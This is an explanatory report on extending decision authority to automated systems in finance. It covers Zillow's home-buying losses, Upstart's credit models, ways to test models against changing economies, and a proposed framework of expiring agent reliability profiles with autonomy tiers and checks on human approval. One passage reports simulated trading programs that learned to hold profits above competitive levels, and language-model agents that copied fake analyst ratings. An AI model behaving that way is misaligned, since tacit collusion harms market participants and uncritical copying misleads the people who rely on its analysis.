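Zillow aimed to earn its money from a fee, not from the resale. On its earnings call of 2 November, Zillow (2021) explained that this required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. It had publicly committed to keeping its return on homes within 2% of break-even in either direction, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 home. Employees told Business Insider that holding a home cost about $225 a day, so a five-week delay would use up nearly all of that $8,000.

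A buyer who offers too little for a house usually fails to get it, while one who offers too much loses money on resale. These errors don't cancel out, because owners choose which offers to accept. An informed owner may well take a high offer but is more likely to turn to a local estate agent after a low one (Mind Matters, 2021).

### Accurate offers can still lose money

Suppose a company makes offers on 300 homes, each worth $400,000. A third of its offers are $20,000 too high, a third are correct and a third are $20,000 too low. Owners accept 10% of the offers overall, about the share Zillow reported among serious sellers.

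| Offer | Made | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too high | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| $20,000 too low | 100 | 2 | 98 |

The average error across all 300 offers is zero, but the company overpays by an average of $12,000, or 3%, on the 30 homes it buys. Its offers on the other 270 are too low by an average of only about $1,300, or 0.3%.

Zillow cited its accuracy on homes it had *not* bought. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said on Bloomberg television that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. The company in the example could truthfully say the same. If offers are right on average and 10% of owners accept, then

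average overpayment on accepted offers = 9 × average shortfall on refused offers

A shortfall of 1% on refused offers could therefore go with an overpayment of 9% on the homes the company bought.

Lenders have a similar problem. An applicant with quotes from several lenders tends to take the cheapest, which often comes from the lender that most underestimates the risk. A lender that lets a system set interest rates should check the system's forecasts on the loans that applicants accepted, not on everyone who received a quote.

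### How the system gained authority

On 25 February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would serve as an initial cash offer on eligible homes in more than 20 cities. The offers covered more than 500,000 properties, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). By June they covered about 900,000, and Zillow expected a new version of the model to add 30% more.

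Owners of these homes could get an offer without filling in a survey or sending photographs. The Real Deal's *Zillow using Zestimate to streamline cash offers for some homes* (2021) reported that the offer was still subject to an inspection and a possible price change. Inspecting a house for problems such as a bad roof couldn't show whether the forecast of the housing market was wrong.

The other change, which Zillow did not announce at the time, affected the pricing analysts. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation that the complaint quotes, reported that automatic add-ons raised analysts' suggested prices by as much as 7%. A former analyst told the investors' lawyers that he could alter other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. He once priced a home at $800,000 and saw the software add $75,000. By his account, add-ons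 applied to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

Former employees disagree about where the add-ons came from. The analyst believed they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, while a former data scientist described them as a separate layer on top of the algorithm. In either case, analysts could no longer correct the final price of an individual home. A firm that removes its staff's power to override a system extends the system's authority, even if the model stays the same. The investors' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes managers overriding the model, which is compatible with analysts losing that power. Managers raised prices across the board, and the software applied the increase to homes that an analyst might have priced lower.

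The company and its former employees gave different accounts of what happened:

| Question | What the company stated | What former employees said |
|---|---|---|
| Why did purchases rise? | Better pricing models and strong demand (August); a decision to buy faster (November) | "Project Ketchup", a push to catch up with the rival Opendoor by raising offers |
| Why did repairs fall behind? | Shortages of labour and supplies, and its own overestimate of how fast it could expand | Zillow cut contractors' rates, and many turned down the work |
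| Why did it lose money? | It could not forecast prices accurately enough | Managers kept paying too much after staff had warned them |

Both sides had reasons to favour their own version, since executives were defending themselves to investors and the analyst's performance rating depended partly on how accurate his prices looked. No court has ruled on whether the employees' accounts are true. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual add-ons until after 2 November 2021, according to the court ruling in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026). That argument seems to accept that the add-ons existed, although defendants sometimes assume an allegation is true for the sake of argument. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million, subject to court approval, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit...*.

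### What the expansion cost

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes on hand at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second quarter | 3,805 | 2,086 | about 3,140 |
| Third quarter | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,790 |

On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, but it still bought 8,594 in the fourth quarter because it had already agreed to. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. It also expected closing Zillow Offers to cost $175 million to $230 million, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Michigan Public (2021) put the total workforce at more than 6,400 people.

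Zillow described its forecast error in terms of its return per home before interest. This was 5.76% in the second quarter, and Zillow expected it to be between −5% and −7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a change from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of between $20,000 and $28,000.

A news story reposted by the AI Incident Database gives an average gross loss of $80,771 per home sold in the third quarter. That figure is misleading because it spreads the write-down on unsold homes over the 3,032 that Zillow sold. The write-down alone comes to about $100,000 per home sold, so without it Zillow would have made a gross profit of about $19,500 on each. Completed sales still looked profitable while losses were building up in the homes Zillow had yet to sell.

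### Four explanations for the loss

Zillow attributed the closure to its failure to forecast prices in an extraordinary market. House prices were still rising in late 2021, but much more slowly than before, and that alone could have caused a loss. If a company expects prices to rise 1.5% a month for four months and they rise only 0.5% a month, its homes will sell for about 4% less than it expected. But Opendoor bought homes in the same market and stayed open, so the market did not force Zillow Offers to close.

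Sellers' choices about which offers to accept probably added to the losses. GeekWire's *How homeowners defeated Zillow’s AI, ultimately leading to Zillow Offers’ demise*, a commentary by the founder of an airfare-prediction company, blames homeowners and notes that Zillow could have backtested its model on past house sales. That test would not have been enough, because past sales don't show which owners would have accepted Zillow's offers. Sellers' choices alone also can't explain the timing of the losses, because owners had been choosing between offers since Zillow Offers began in 2018, including in the quarters when it made unusually high returns.

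Zillow faced a shortage of renovation capacity, and may have caused some of it by paying contractors too little. One contractor told Business Insider that Redfin, another home buyer, paid $2.25 a foot for painting when Zillow paid $1.35. Delays raised holding costs and meant that Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead. But most of the loss expected for the fourth quarter was on homes that Zillow had agreed to buy but did not yet own at the end of September. No contractor had delayed work on those homes, so the agreed prices were already too high.

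The decision to bid higher and buy faster best explains the size of the loss. Zillow's finance chief acknowledged on the November call that the company had chosen to speed up purchases while its forecasting process was not keeping up with the market. The third-quarter write-down was about $31,000 per home on hand. If Zillow had still held only the 1,422 homes it had in March, the same write-down per home would have totaled about $44 million instead of $304 million.

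The add-ons' share of that $31,000 is harder to determine. That sum is nearly 8% of the price of a $400,000 home, and the former data scientist estimated that add-ons raised offers by 7% to 8% on average by July. The match is suggestive, but the write-down also includes selling costs, and slower price growth would have hurt Zillow even without add-ons. Current and former employees, competitors and business partners told BloombergQuint that the failure came from how Zillow used its tools, not from bad data or faulty code. That seems broadly right if using a forecast beyond its proven accuracy counts as misuse.

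### What competitors did differently

Some competitors kept people involved when their models were least reliable. Orchard, which lends against a customer's old home and manages its sale, relied on automated valuation for about 70% of its process, according to The Real Deal's *Hubris vs. machines vs. humans* (2021). People did the rest and stepped in when there were too few comparable properties. Its chief executive wanted the system to distinguish high-confidence valuations from low-confidence ones. Zillow's add-ons, by contrast, left analysts unable to lower a price they doubted, according to employees.

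The comparison doesn't prove that human review saves a home-buying business. Orchard had a different business model, and Redfin, which also valued human judgement, closed its own home-buying arm in November 2022. Zillow could also abandon home buying more easily than Opendoor could, because it had a profitable website.

### What Zillow could have known in early 2021

The clearest warning was that Zillow's return per home exceeded its own 2% limit, reaching 6.68% in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.49% in the first quarter of 2021. Investors welcomed these profits. Some of the improvement came from lower costs, but Zillow acknowledged that much of it came from rising house prices. For a company that relies on forecasts, an unexpectedly large profit is evidence of error, just as a loss is. Zillow rightly inferred that its offers had been too low, but it had not shown that it could forecast well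 enough to raise them safely. A rule written in advance could have kept the pace of buying steady until returns came back within the limit.

Zillow could also have seen that its accuracy figures did not measure how well it forecast resale prices. GeekWire (2021) reported a median error of 1.9% for homes already on the market, so half of those estimates were off by more than that. The figure covered estimates of current value rather than of the price several months later, and many owners who ask for a cash offer have not yet listed their homes. A better test would have compared the resale prices of homes Zillow had bought with its original forecasts, after adjusting for the general rise in prices.

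The past sales were weaker evidence than their number suggested, because an error in forecasting the market affects every home a company holds at the time. With a correlation of only 0.1 between homes, the correction used for the example lender's batches reduces the first quarter's 1,965 sales to the equivalent of about ten independent ones. Most of those sales also took place while prices were rising fast, so they could not show how the system would perform once growth slowed.

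In early 2021, Zillow could not have known when price growth would slow or by how much. It also could not have known how the add-ons would perform, since it had not yet introduced them on a large scale. A trial in two of its roughly 25 markets would have given it some evidence of their performance, because the share of owners accepting offers would have changed within weeks. Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) reports that one employee in southern California told Business Insider that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. That is far above the company's own figure of 10%, presumably because the two figures count different groups of sellers, but a sudden rise in either would be a reason to check for overpayment.

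The resale results would have taken longer, because homes bought with higher offers in June would have sold between about September and December. A trial would therefore have delayed the expansion until at least the autumn and let Opendoor pull further ahead. Zillow instead bought more than 18,000 homes in the second half of the year, most of them before it could know how the June purchases had turned out.

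## Credit models through the pandemic and the rise in interest rates

Rising house prices made Zillow's results look better than they were, and government relief did the same for American lenders. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, but Congress sent money to most households, raised unemployment benefits and paused payments on federal student loans. Many lenders also let customers postpone other payments. Much of this help ended in 2021. Inflation then passed 9% in mid-2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. A credit model tested in one of these periods could look much better or worse in the next.

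### How a bad system could have passed in 2020

Upstart (2022) reported in a presentation that it had about 50% fewer defaults than it expected during the relief period of 2020. Suppose the example lender had tested its own system in that period, and that 8% of the system's loans would default in normal conditions. If relief payments halved defaults, only 4% would default during the test. The lender's test covers 3,300 loans and passes a system with up to about 175 defaults, a standard meant to exclude default rates of 6% or more. This system would have about 132 defaults and would almost certainly pass. Once the relief ended, the default rate on similar loans would return to 8%. A larger sample from the same period would not have corrected the result, because relief payments would have halved its defaults too.

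A better design compares loans made at the same time, with the lender randomly assigning applications to the system or to underwriters. If 4% of the system's loans defaulted and only 2.5% of the underwriters' did, relief payments could not explain the difference, since both groups of borrowers received them. About 1,700 loans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the comparison would not reveal a weakness that appears only in a recession, such as a tendency to approve people with insecure jobs.

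### Ranking borrowers is easier than predicting how many will default

A model can keep putting borrowers in the right order of risk while badly underestimating how many will default. In a made-up example, 1,500 of the lender's 2,000 monthly borrowers have high scores and 500 have low scores:

| | High scorers who default | Low scorers who default | All borrowers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 2% | 14% | 5% | 0.74 |
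| Worse conditions | 3% | 21% | 7.5% | 0.74 |

Defaults rise by half, but AUC barely changes because it measures only how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. A lender that checked only for a minimum AUC would see no problem.

Upstart defended its model mainly by pointing to how well it ranked borrowers by risk. *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), written by the company's chief executive, compares Upstart's risk grades with FICO, the standard American credit score, using almost two million loans made from 2018 to 2021. Borrowers in the worst Upstart grade defaulted at an annual rate of 11.5%, about 16 times the 0.7% rate in the best grade. Borrowers with FICO scores below 640 defaulted at a rate of 10.7%, about three times the 3.6% rate for those with scores of 700 or more.

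This is good evidence that the grades contained information FICO scores lacked, but it probably exaggerates the advantage. The data cover only borrowers Upstart's model approved. Someone with a low FICO score had to look good in other ways to get a loan, so the low scorers in the data were probably safer than low scorers in general. The comparison also combines four years of loans, which hides how much the default rate changed from year to year.

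### What happened to Upstart's loans from 2021 and 2022

Upstart sets a target return for each *vintage*, the loans made in one quarter. The table compares selected targets with the returns that Upstart expected in July 2022:

| Loans made in | Target annual return | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 9.3% | 13.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 8.4% | 8.2% |
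| Second quarter of 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| First quarter of 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% |

All 12 vintages from 2018 to 2020 were on course to beat their targets, and all five later ones were on course to miss. An investor who judged the model at the end of 2020, on three years of results, would have seen only successes. As at Zillow, the unusually high returns also reflected forecasting errors.

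Girouard attributed the change to the relief payments and their end, and argued that nobody could expect a risk model to predict major economic events or policy changes. The argument is reasonable, but a firm that accepts it should not treat a model's record under one set of economic and policy conditions as grounds for giving it authority under the next.

The losses were uneven. Banks and credit unions generally kept the loans to safer borrowers, and every 2018 to 2021 vintage they held was still expected to meet its target. Institutional investors bought most of the riskier loans. A lender worried about a change in economic conditions could therefore give a system authority over its safest applicants first.

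Outside evidence supports part of this account. S&P Global (2022) reported in March that an analyst had downgraded Upstart's shares because more borrowers were falling behind on securitised loans from 2021. (In a *securitisation*, a company pools loans and sells investors notes that are repaid from the borrowers' payments.) But KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, reported that investors in one Upstart securitisation from September 2021 had been repaid all $671 million of their notes by April 2026. Both reports can be true because investors in such notes usually get paid before whoever owns the rest of the pool, so the notes can be repaid even when the loans earn far less than their target.

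The lending eventually slowed because banks and investors, whose money was at stake, paused or reduced their funding in 2022. Upstart reported that its partners made $1.5 billion of loans in the last quarter of that year, 62% less than a year before, and that the share of rate requests that led to a loan fell from 24% to 11%.

### Separating the economy from the model's mistakes

In 2023 Upstart introduced the Upstart Macro Index to estimate how much the economy was adding to defaults. A value of 1.0 is what the company considers the long-run average, and 1.25 means the economy is raising defaults by 25%. The index has been above 1.0 since February 2022. It peaked at 1.68 in January 2024 and stood at 1.49 in July 2026, according to Upstart (2026).

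Upstart's model predicts each month whether a borrower will be up to date, late or in default, using the calendar date and thousands of facts about the borrower and the loan. Upstart then compares the model's predictions for different dates, controlling for borrower and loan characteristics, and attributes the difference to the economy. Because the model uses late payments, Upstart doesn't have to wait the three to five months it can take for a missed payment to become a default (Upstart, 2026).

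But other things change with the date too. Suppose a lender expects 100 defaults and gets 150. The economy may have raised defaults by 50%, or it may have raised them by 20% while the lender attracted applicants who were 25% riskier in some way the model did not measure, since 1.2 × 1.25 is also 1.5. Better debt collection could push the index in the other direction. Upstart's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits investments in loan servicing with helping to cut the delinquency rate on personal and small loans by 22% in a year. Unless the model adjusts for such a change, the index would show it as an improvement in the economy.

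Upstart reports that the index is highly correlated with inflation, interest rates and the personal savings rate. This is only weak evidence that the economy contributed to Upstart's shortfall, because many economic series moved together in these few years. Industry-wide data in Upstart's 2022 presentation are more useful. They show late payments on personal loans, credit cards and car loans falling in early 2021 and then returning to earlier levels or higher. So the economy was clearly part of the cause, but these data don't show that it caused all of the shortfall.

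Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) forecasts that every vintage from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024 will miss its target, as will the vintage from the fourth quarter of 2024. Upstart says defaults are typically lower than expected if the index falls significantly after a loan is made. The loans from early 2024 were made near the index's peak, and the index was between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025. If Upstart had priced those loans for conditions at the peak, they should have done better than expected. Either the company assumed milder conditions when it priced them, or something other than the economy went wrong.

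An outsider can't tell which, because the index doesn't show what Upstart assumed when it priced a loan. In an example from Upstart's podcast *Leaders in Lending*, loans priced for an index of 2.0 have about 10% fewer defaults than expected if the index turns out to be 1.8. To check the company's explanation, an investor would need the assumption used for each vintage and the index as first published. Upstart used to revise its readings. It lowered one March figure from 1.42 to 1.37, and in February 2026 it applied a new treatment of partial losses to all past vintages. These changes were small. Since July 2026 the company has changed published readings only to fix errors or after a major upgrade, which makes future checks easier.

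The 2026 filing also reports that loans made from the second quarter of 2023 onwards should together earn about their target of 10.8% a year. That start date excludes the loans made in 2021 and 2022. A lender that judges a model on its record should choose the start date before looking at the results.

### Testing on a later period

The simplest defence is an *out-of-time test*, in which the lender trains the model on one period's loans and tests it on a later period's. The Upstart monitor also used one. Testing on loans held back from the training period can overstate future accuracy, because those loans come from the same economy. *PDx* (2025), a paper on default models for digital lenders, points out this problem in many studies.

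*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) compares a logistic regression, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) and a new model that uses the path of a borrower's accounts over time. As is usual, all three had a somewhat lower AUC on later loans than on loans from the training period, but their order did not change, with the new model first. A lender could reasonably use such a test to choose between models, but if the economy was much the same in the later period, the test gives little evidence of how the models would perform under different economic conditions.

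Some machine-learning models have done well in a crisis. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) forecast credit spreads in China, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to riskier borrowers. From 2020 to 2022, machine-learning models trained on a rolling six-month window beat a model based on traditional credit ratings. But markets show credit spreads immediately, while a lender that counts defaults over 12 months can't retrain on the complete results of loans made in the past six months.

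### Replaying a past downturn

In a replay, the lender trains a model only on data from before a crisis, then feeds it applications in date order and compares its forecasts with what happened. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) did this with a large financial company's credit-card data, training a logistic regression and a neural network on data from 2003 to 2005. It then monitored both models from January 2007 to August 2008 with a statistical alarm. The alarm was designed to detect a change in how applicants' characteristics related to default, as long as possible before the December 2007 downturn.

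A replay tests the model against real behaviour, including combinations of events that nobody would have invented, but the model may have been designed with hindsight. Upstart's annual report describes a backtest in which its current tools for handling the economy would have done better in the volatile period since 2022. Upstart built those tools after much of that period had passed, so the result is weak evidence about how they would perform in the next volatile period. The lender should choose the model and the alarm before it runs the replay, and keep at least one past crisis for a final test.

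The problem is worse for language models because their training data may cover the events in the test. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model named COVID-19 as a risk when it analysed company earnings calls from 2019. Telling the model to ignore later events did not help. In another study, models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues, so removing names from old loan files may not be enough either. In a third study, all six models from 2026 showed hindsight when given a date.

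Trading results suggest how much difference this can make. In one study cited by Ren and colleagues, trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51% to 62% once the agents traded past the end of their models' training data. In another, the advantages reported for language-model strategies largely disappeared when tested over 20 years and more than 100 stocks. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. A lender could test models trained only on text from before the crisis, but these would not be the system it wants to deploy. This is another reason to forecast default with a conventional score, which the lender can retrain on data from before any chosen date.

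### Supervisory scenarios

Supervisors also write hypothetical recession scenarios for banks to test themselves against. The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test for large banks assumed that unemployment would rise to 10% and house prices would fall by a third. The example lender could estimate from past data how defaults respond to unemployment, apply that relation to such a scenario, and check whether it could absorb the losses. If each extra percentage point of unemployment had added 0.8 points to its default rate, a five-point rise in unemployment would take the default rate from 5% to 9%.

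The same calculation would have failed in 2020, when unemployment rose by about 11 points. It would have predicted a default rate of nearly 14%, but if relief payments had halved the lender's usual rate, the actual rate would have been 2.5%. A scenario tests whether the lender could survive particular conditions, but the lender estimates defaults under those conditions by assuming that the old relation between unemployment and defaults still holds, and a new regime can change that relation. The lender should therefore also test cases in which the relation is much stronger than before.

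### The population stability index

Replays and scenarios are occasional exercises. Between them, lenders commonly monitor the *population stability index* (PSI), which measures how far current applicants differ from those in the data used to build the model. The lender divides applicants into bands, usually by score. If *q* is a band's share of applicants in the original data and *p* is its share now, then

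PSI = sum over all bands of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

| Score band | Original share | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.069 |

By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher suggests that the lender may need a new model. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) attribute these thresholds to an earlier writer, Lewis, and note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

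The meaning of an index value depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of current applicants). With ten bands and 100 applicants, that average is 0.09, and the index exceeds 0.10 by chance about a third of the time. With 4,000 applicants, the average is about 0.002, so a value of 0.05 would be far larger than chance would normally produce, yet it would still count as stable. A significance test, by contrast, detects changes too small to matter when there are enough applicants.

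The index also doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. If the shares of low and high scorers in the table had moved the other way, to 40% and 20%, the total would still be 0.069. Suppose 10% of low scorers, 4% of middle scorers and 1% of high scorers default. The expected default rate would fall from 4.9% to 4.0% with the shift in the table, but rise to 5.8% with the opposite shift.

The PSI's most serious gap is that it measures who applies, not how they repay. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) gives the example of a borrower whom a model rated as good but who lost his job in the pandemic and defaulted, although his application had not changed. The index can also give false alarms. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit company checks everyone's file for marketing, so every customer gains an extra credit enquiry and looks riskier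 without being so. A high PSI is a good reason to investigate, but a low one does not show that a system will cope with new economic conditions.

### A threshold with scenarios and triggers

The example lender could combine these tests into a requirement for economic stability. The figures below are illustrative, and the lender would set its own according to how much it could afford to lose.

| Scenario | Test | Required result |
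|---|---|---|
| Relief and its end | Compare the system's loans with underwriters' loans made in the same months | System's default rate no more than a fifth higher |
| Recession of 2007–2009 | Train on earlier loans, replay applications from 2006 and 2007 | Defaults at most 10% |
| Inflation and higher interest rates | Train on loans up to 2020, replay applications from 2021 | Defaults at most 8% |
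| Supervisory recession | Apply the scenario, then double the past effect of unemployment | Losses within the lender's budget |

In every replay, the lender should also check that the approval-rate ratio stays above 0.80, because a recession may affect groups differently. A new lender would have to buy older data from a credit bureau. With that data, it could test a credit score but probably not an agent that reads payslips, because it would have no payslips from 2006.

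Passing these tests would not protect the lender from a regime that none of them covers. It also needs *economic triggers*, conditions under which decisions go back to people:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Unemployment, averaged over three months, is half a point above its lowest level of the past year | People review approvals in the riskiest bands |
| Missed first payments are 25% above forecast for two months running | People review all approvals |
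| Missed first payments are 25% below forecast for two months running, or the government announces broad relief | The period stops counting as evidence for more authority |
| Approvals fall by a fifth in a month without a change of policy | People review a random sample of refusals |

The third trigger matters because good results caused by relief are misleading too. Requiring two months limits false alarms. If the lender expects 40 of its 2,000 monthly borrowers to miss their first payment, chance alone will raise the number to 50 or more in about one month in 15, but in both months of a given pair only about once in 240.

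In the third quarter of 2025, Upstart's models responded automatically to a modest rise in the macro index by approving fewer people and charging more. The share of requests that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. At the earlier rate, the same requests would have produced about 16% more loans. The index then fell back, and Upstart (2025) called the episode a "speed bump". American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) was more critical. Some applicants probably missed out on a loan or a better price because of a temporary signal, which is a reason to have triggers call in reviewers instead of simply tightening the model.

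This works only if the lender has reviewers. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 4,000 applications a month takes about 1,300 hours, or nine full-time staff. A lender that has dismissed its underwriters could slow its lending and have two or three people review the riskiest cases. People may not judge better than the model in new economic conditions, since underwriters may have no experience of them either. Their main advantage is that once a manager tells them relief payments have ended, they can take it into account the same day.

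### Would lenders have to wait a decade?

One objection is that these requirements would block any extension of authority. The American expansion that began in 2009 lasted more than ten years, so a lender that insisted on observing its system through a full cycle of growth and recession might have waited until 2020, and then learned little from a recession in which defaults fell. Few AI systems stay in use for even a fifth of that time.

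The objection is right about live observation, but past data can supply much of the missing experience, at least for a conventional score. For the rest, the lender can limit what it stands to lose:

largest number of loans outstanding = affordable loss ÷ (rise in the default rate × loss per default)

Suppose the lender can afford to lose an extra $500,000, its worst scenario raises the default rate by seven percentage points, and each default loses it $1,400. It could have about 5,100 of the system's loans outstanding at once. At 500 loans a month, it would reach that limit in about ten months if nobody repaid early. It could raise the limit as it gathered evidence from other economic conditions, without waiting for a full cycle.

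A cap on losses does not help applicants whom the system wrongly refuses. A model retrained on the bad loans of 2021 might keep refusing people who would repay once conditions improved. To address this, the lender would need to keep approving a small random sample of applicants in both strong and weak economies, or leave the final decision with people for longer.

### When many firms use similar systems

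A test at a single lender cannot show what happens when its competitors use similar systems. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five refuse one in ten. Each lender would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases. In a downturn, lenders with similar models might also cut approvals at the same time, which would prevent borrowers from refinancing as planned and cause more of them to default.

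The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In the Bank's 2026 survey, third parties supplied more than half of firms' most important AI systems. This suggests that many firms could share such weaknesses, but the survey doesn't show how many rely on the same model.

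Trading experiments show how similar behaviour can arise without any agreement. Sisodia cites Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), who simulated markets in which programs received information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. The programs learned to limit their trading, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this could happen. In the first, programs traded cautiously until a price movement suggested that somebody had traded heavily, then traded aggressively in response, which made it unprofitable for any one program to trade heavily. In the second, programs stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results, even though doing so would have been profitable on average. Because they all learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake. The second is more worrying for lenders because it requires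 no strategy. But these were simple learning programs in a simulated market, and a lender's model does not see its competitors' decisions minute by minute.

Evidence on whether language models act alike is mixed. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which trading agents built on language models followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. That is reassuring if the agents have different information, but agents that use the same model and data could still reach the same decision without copying each other. In another simulation Ren and colleagues cite, agents with similar prompts did behave alike. Other models copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. Nobody has yet established which tendency dominates in live markets.

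A lender can ask its vendor how many competitors use the same model, and it can add a scenario in which other lenders stop refinancing its customers. It can't examine other lenders' systems, but a supervisor could send the same few thousand invented applications to many of them and count the creditworthy applicants that every system refuses.

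## Agent Reliability Profiles: a proposal for authority that expires

Evidence about an AI agent can go out of date when the economy changes, a vendor replaces the model, or the agent gets a new tool. The American agencies' April 2026 guidance on models excludes agents, so it gives banks no common way to record what they know about an agent or when that knowledge expires. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft they circulated for comment in September 2026 through MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu previously led the OCC as Acting Comptroller.

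Under the proposal, a bank would write an *Agent Reliability Profile* for each agent it uses. The profile sets out what the agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits, and it lapses after a fixed period or after certain changes. When a profile lapses, its evidence has expired, and the bank's managers make a new decision about the agent. The agent loses its authority automatically only if the bank has made that authority conditional on a current profile.

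### One testable claim about one agent

Each profile makes a single claim, that the agent works reliably within a boundary. Four things fix the boundary:

- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does without a person, and who takes over when it can't continue.
- **Field of use:** the task, data, customers and jurisdiction. Hsu and colleagues call this the "operational design domain", a term from automated driving.
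- **Actions:** one list of what the agent may do and another of what it may not.
- **Controls:** the surrounding safeguards, such as spending caps, restricted logins and a tested way to stop the agent.

The claim covers one deployment rather than a product, because the same software poses a different risk at a bank that lets it change records than at one that lets it only read them. A test can also show that any part of the claim is wrong. For example, the list of actions is wrong if the agent's login lets it do something the list forbids.

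The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. They range from reading a file, through releasing a payment, which is irreversible, to creating further agents, which comes last because it extends what the agent can do. Hsu and colleagues consider an unsupervised agent that reads records less risky, based on its actions alone, than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

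The tiers are:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Nobody needs to, because a person does the work |
| T1 | Carries out single actions when a person asks | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving each important action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover |
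| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, which moves into a tested safe state |

T2 corresponds to acting with approval, while T3 and T4 split what Han calls acting autonomously. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous, because people who supervise reliable automation tend to become slow and inattentive. A T4 agent that stops safely may be a better choice than a T3 agent that hands a problem to someone who isn't ready for it.

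### Approval logs as evidence of real review

To establish that an agent is at T2, a bank has to switch on an approval button and show from its approval log that people review what they approve. If they accept everything at once, the agent counts as T3, whatever its settings.

The log provides several signs. Reviewers who read the files take time over them, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. The bank should also check that the screen shows reviewers which account or customer an action will affect. In a hypothetical example, two teams of underwriters each review 4,000 of the agent's proposals:

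| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per file | 14 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Proposals edited | 6% | 0.1% |
| Proposals rejected | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Likely tier | T2 | T3 |

The rejection rate means little by itself. Team B's eight rejections could mean that the agent misread 2% of files and the team caught a tenth of those mistakes, or that the agent misread only 0.2% and the team caught nearly all of them.

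Planted errors help distinguish the two. The lender occasionally inserts a proposal that is clearly wrong, such as refusing an applicant who meets every condition of the lending policy, and records whether the reviewer notices. The test is harmless because the software blocks the proposal before it takes effect. If Team A caught 45 of 50 planted errors, the lender could claim with 95% confidence that the team catches at least 80% of errors like these. The lender could then use this measurement instead of assuming that underwriters catch nine mistakes in ten.

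Real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, and reviewers who know about the test may be more careful for a while. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual real cases. They also want protections for staff, because a manager could use the results to punish individuals.

If a lender's log shows that its reviewers approve everything, that is a reason to repair the review or reduce the agent's powers. Removing the reviewers could still do harm, because an agent that reaches T3 through careless approval may not have been built to recognise a difficult case and ask for help, as one designed for T3 would be.

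### Three levels of assurance

The draft separates how much an agent may do from how good the evidence about it is. The evidence has three levels:

| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings but runs no tests | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2: Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own systems | We found no critical control failure under the conditions we tested |
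| 3: Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | Somebody else tested it and found the same |

Even at Level 1, the profile must show a conflict if the bank's policy gives the agent read-only access but its login can change records. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has also run in a shared test environment, where banks can compare results. The label doesn't raise the agent's level, because the shared environment differs from the bank's own.

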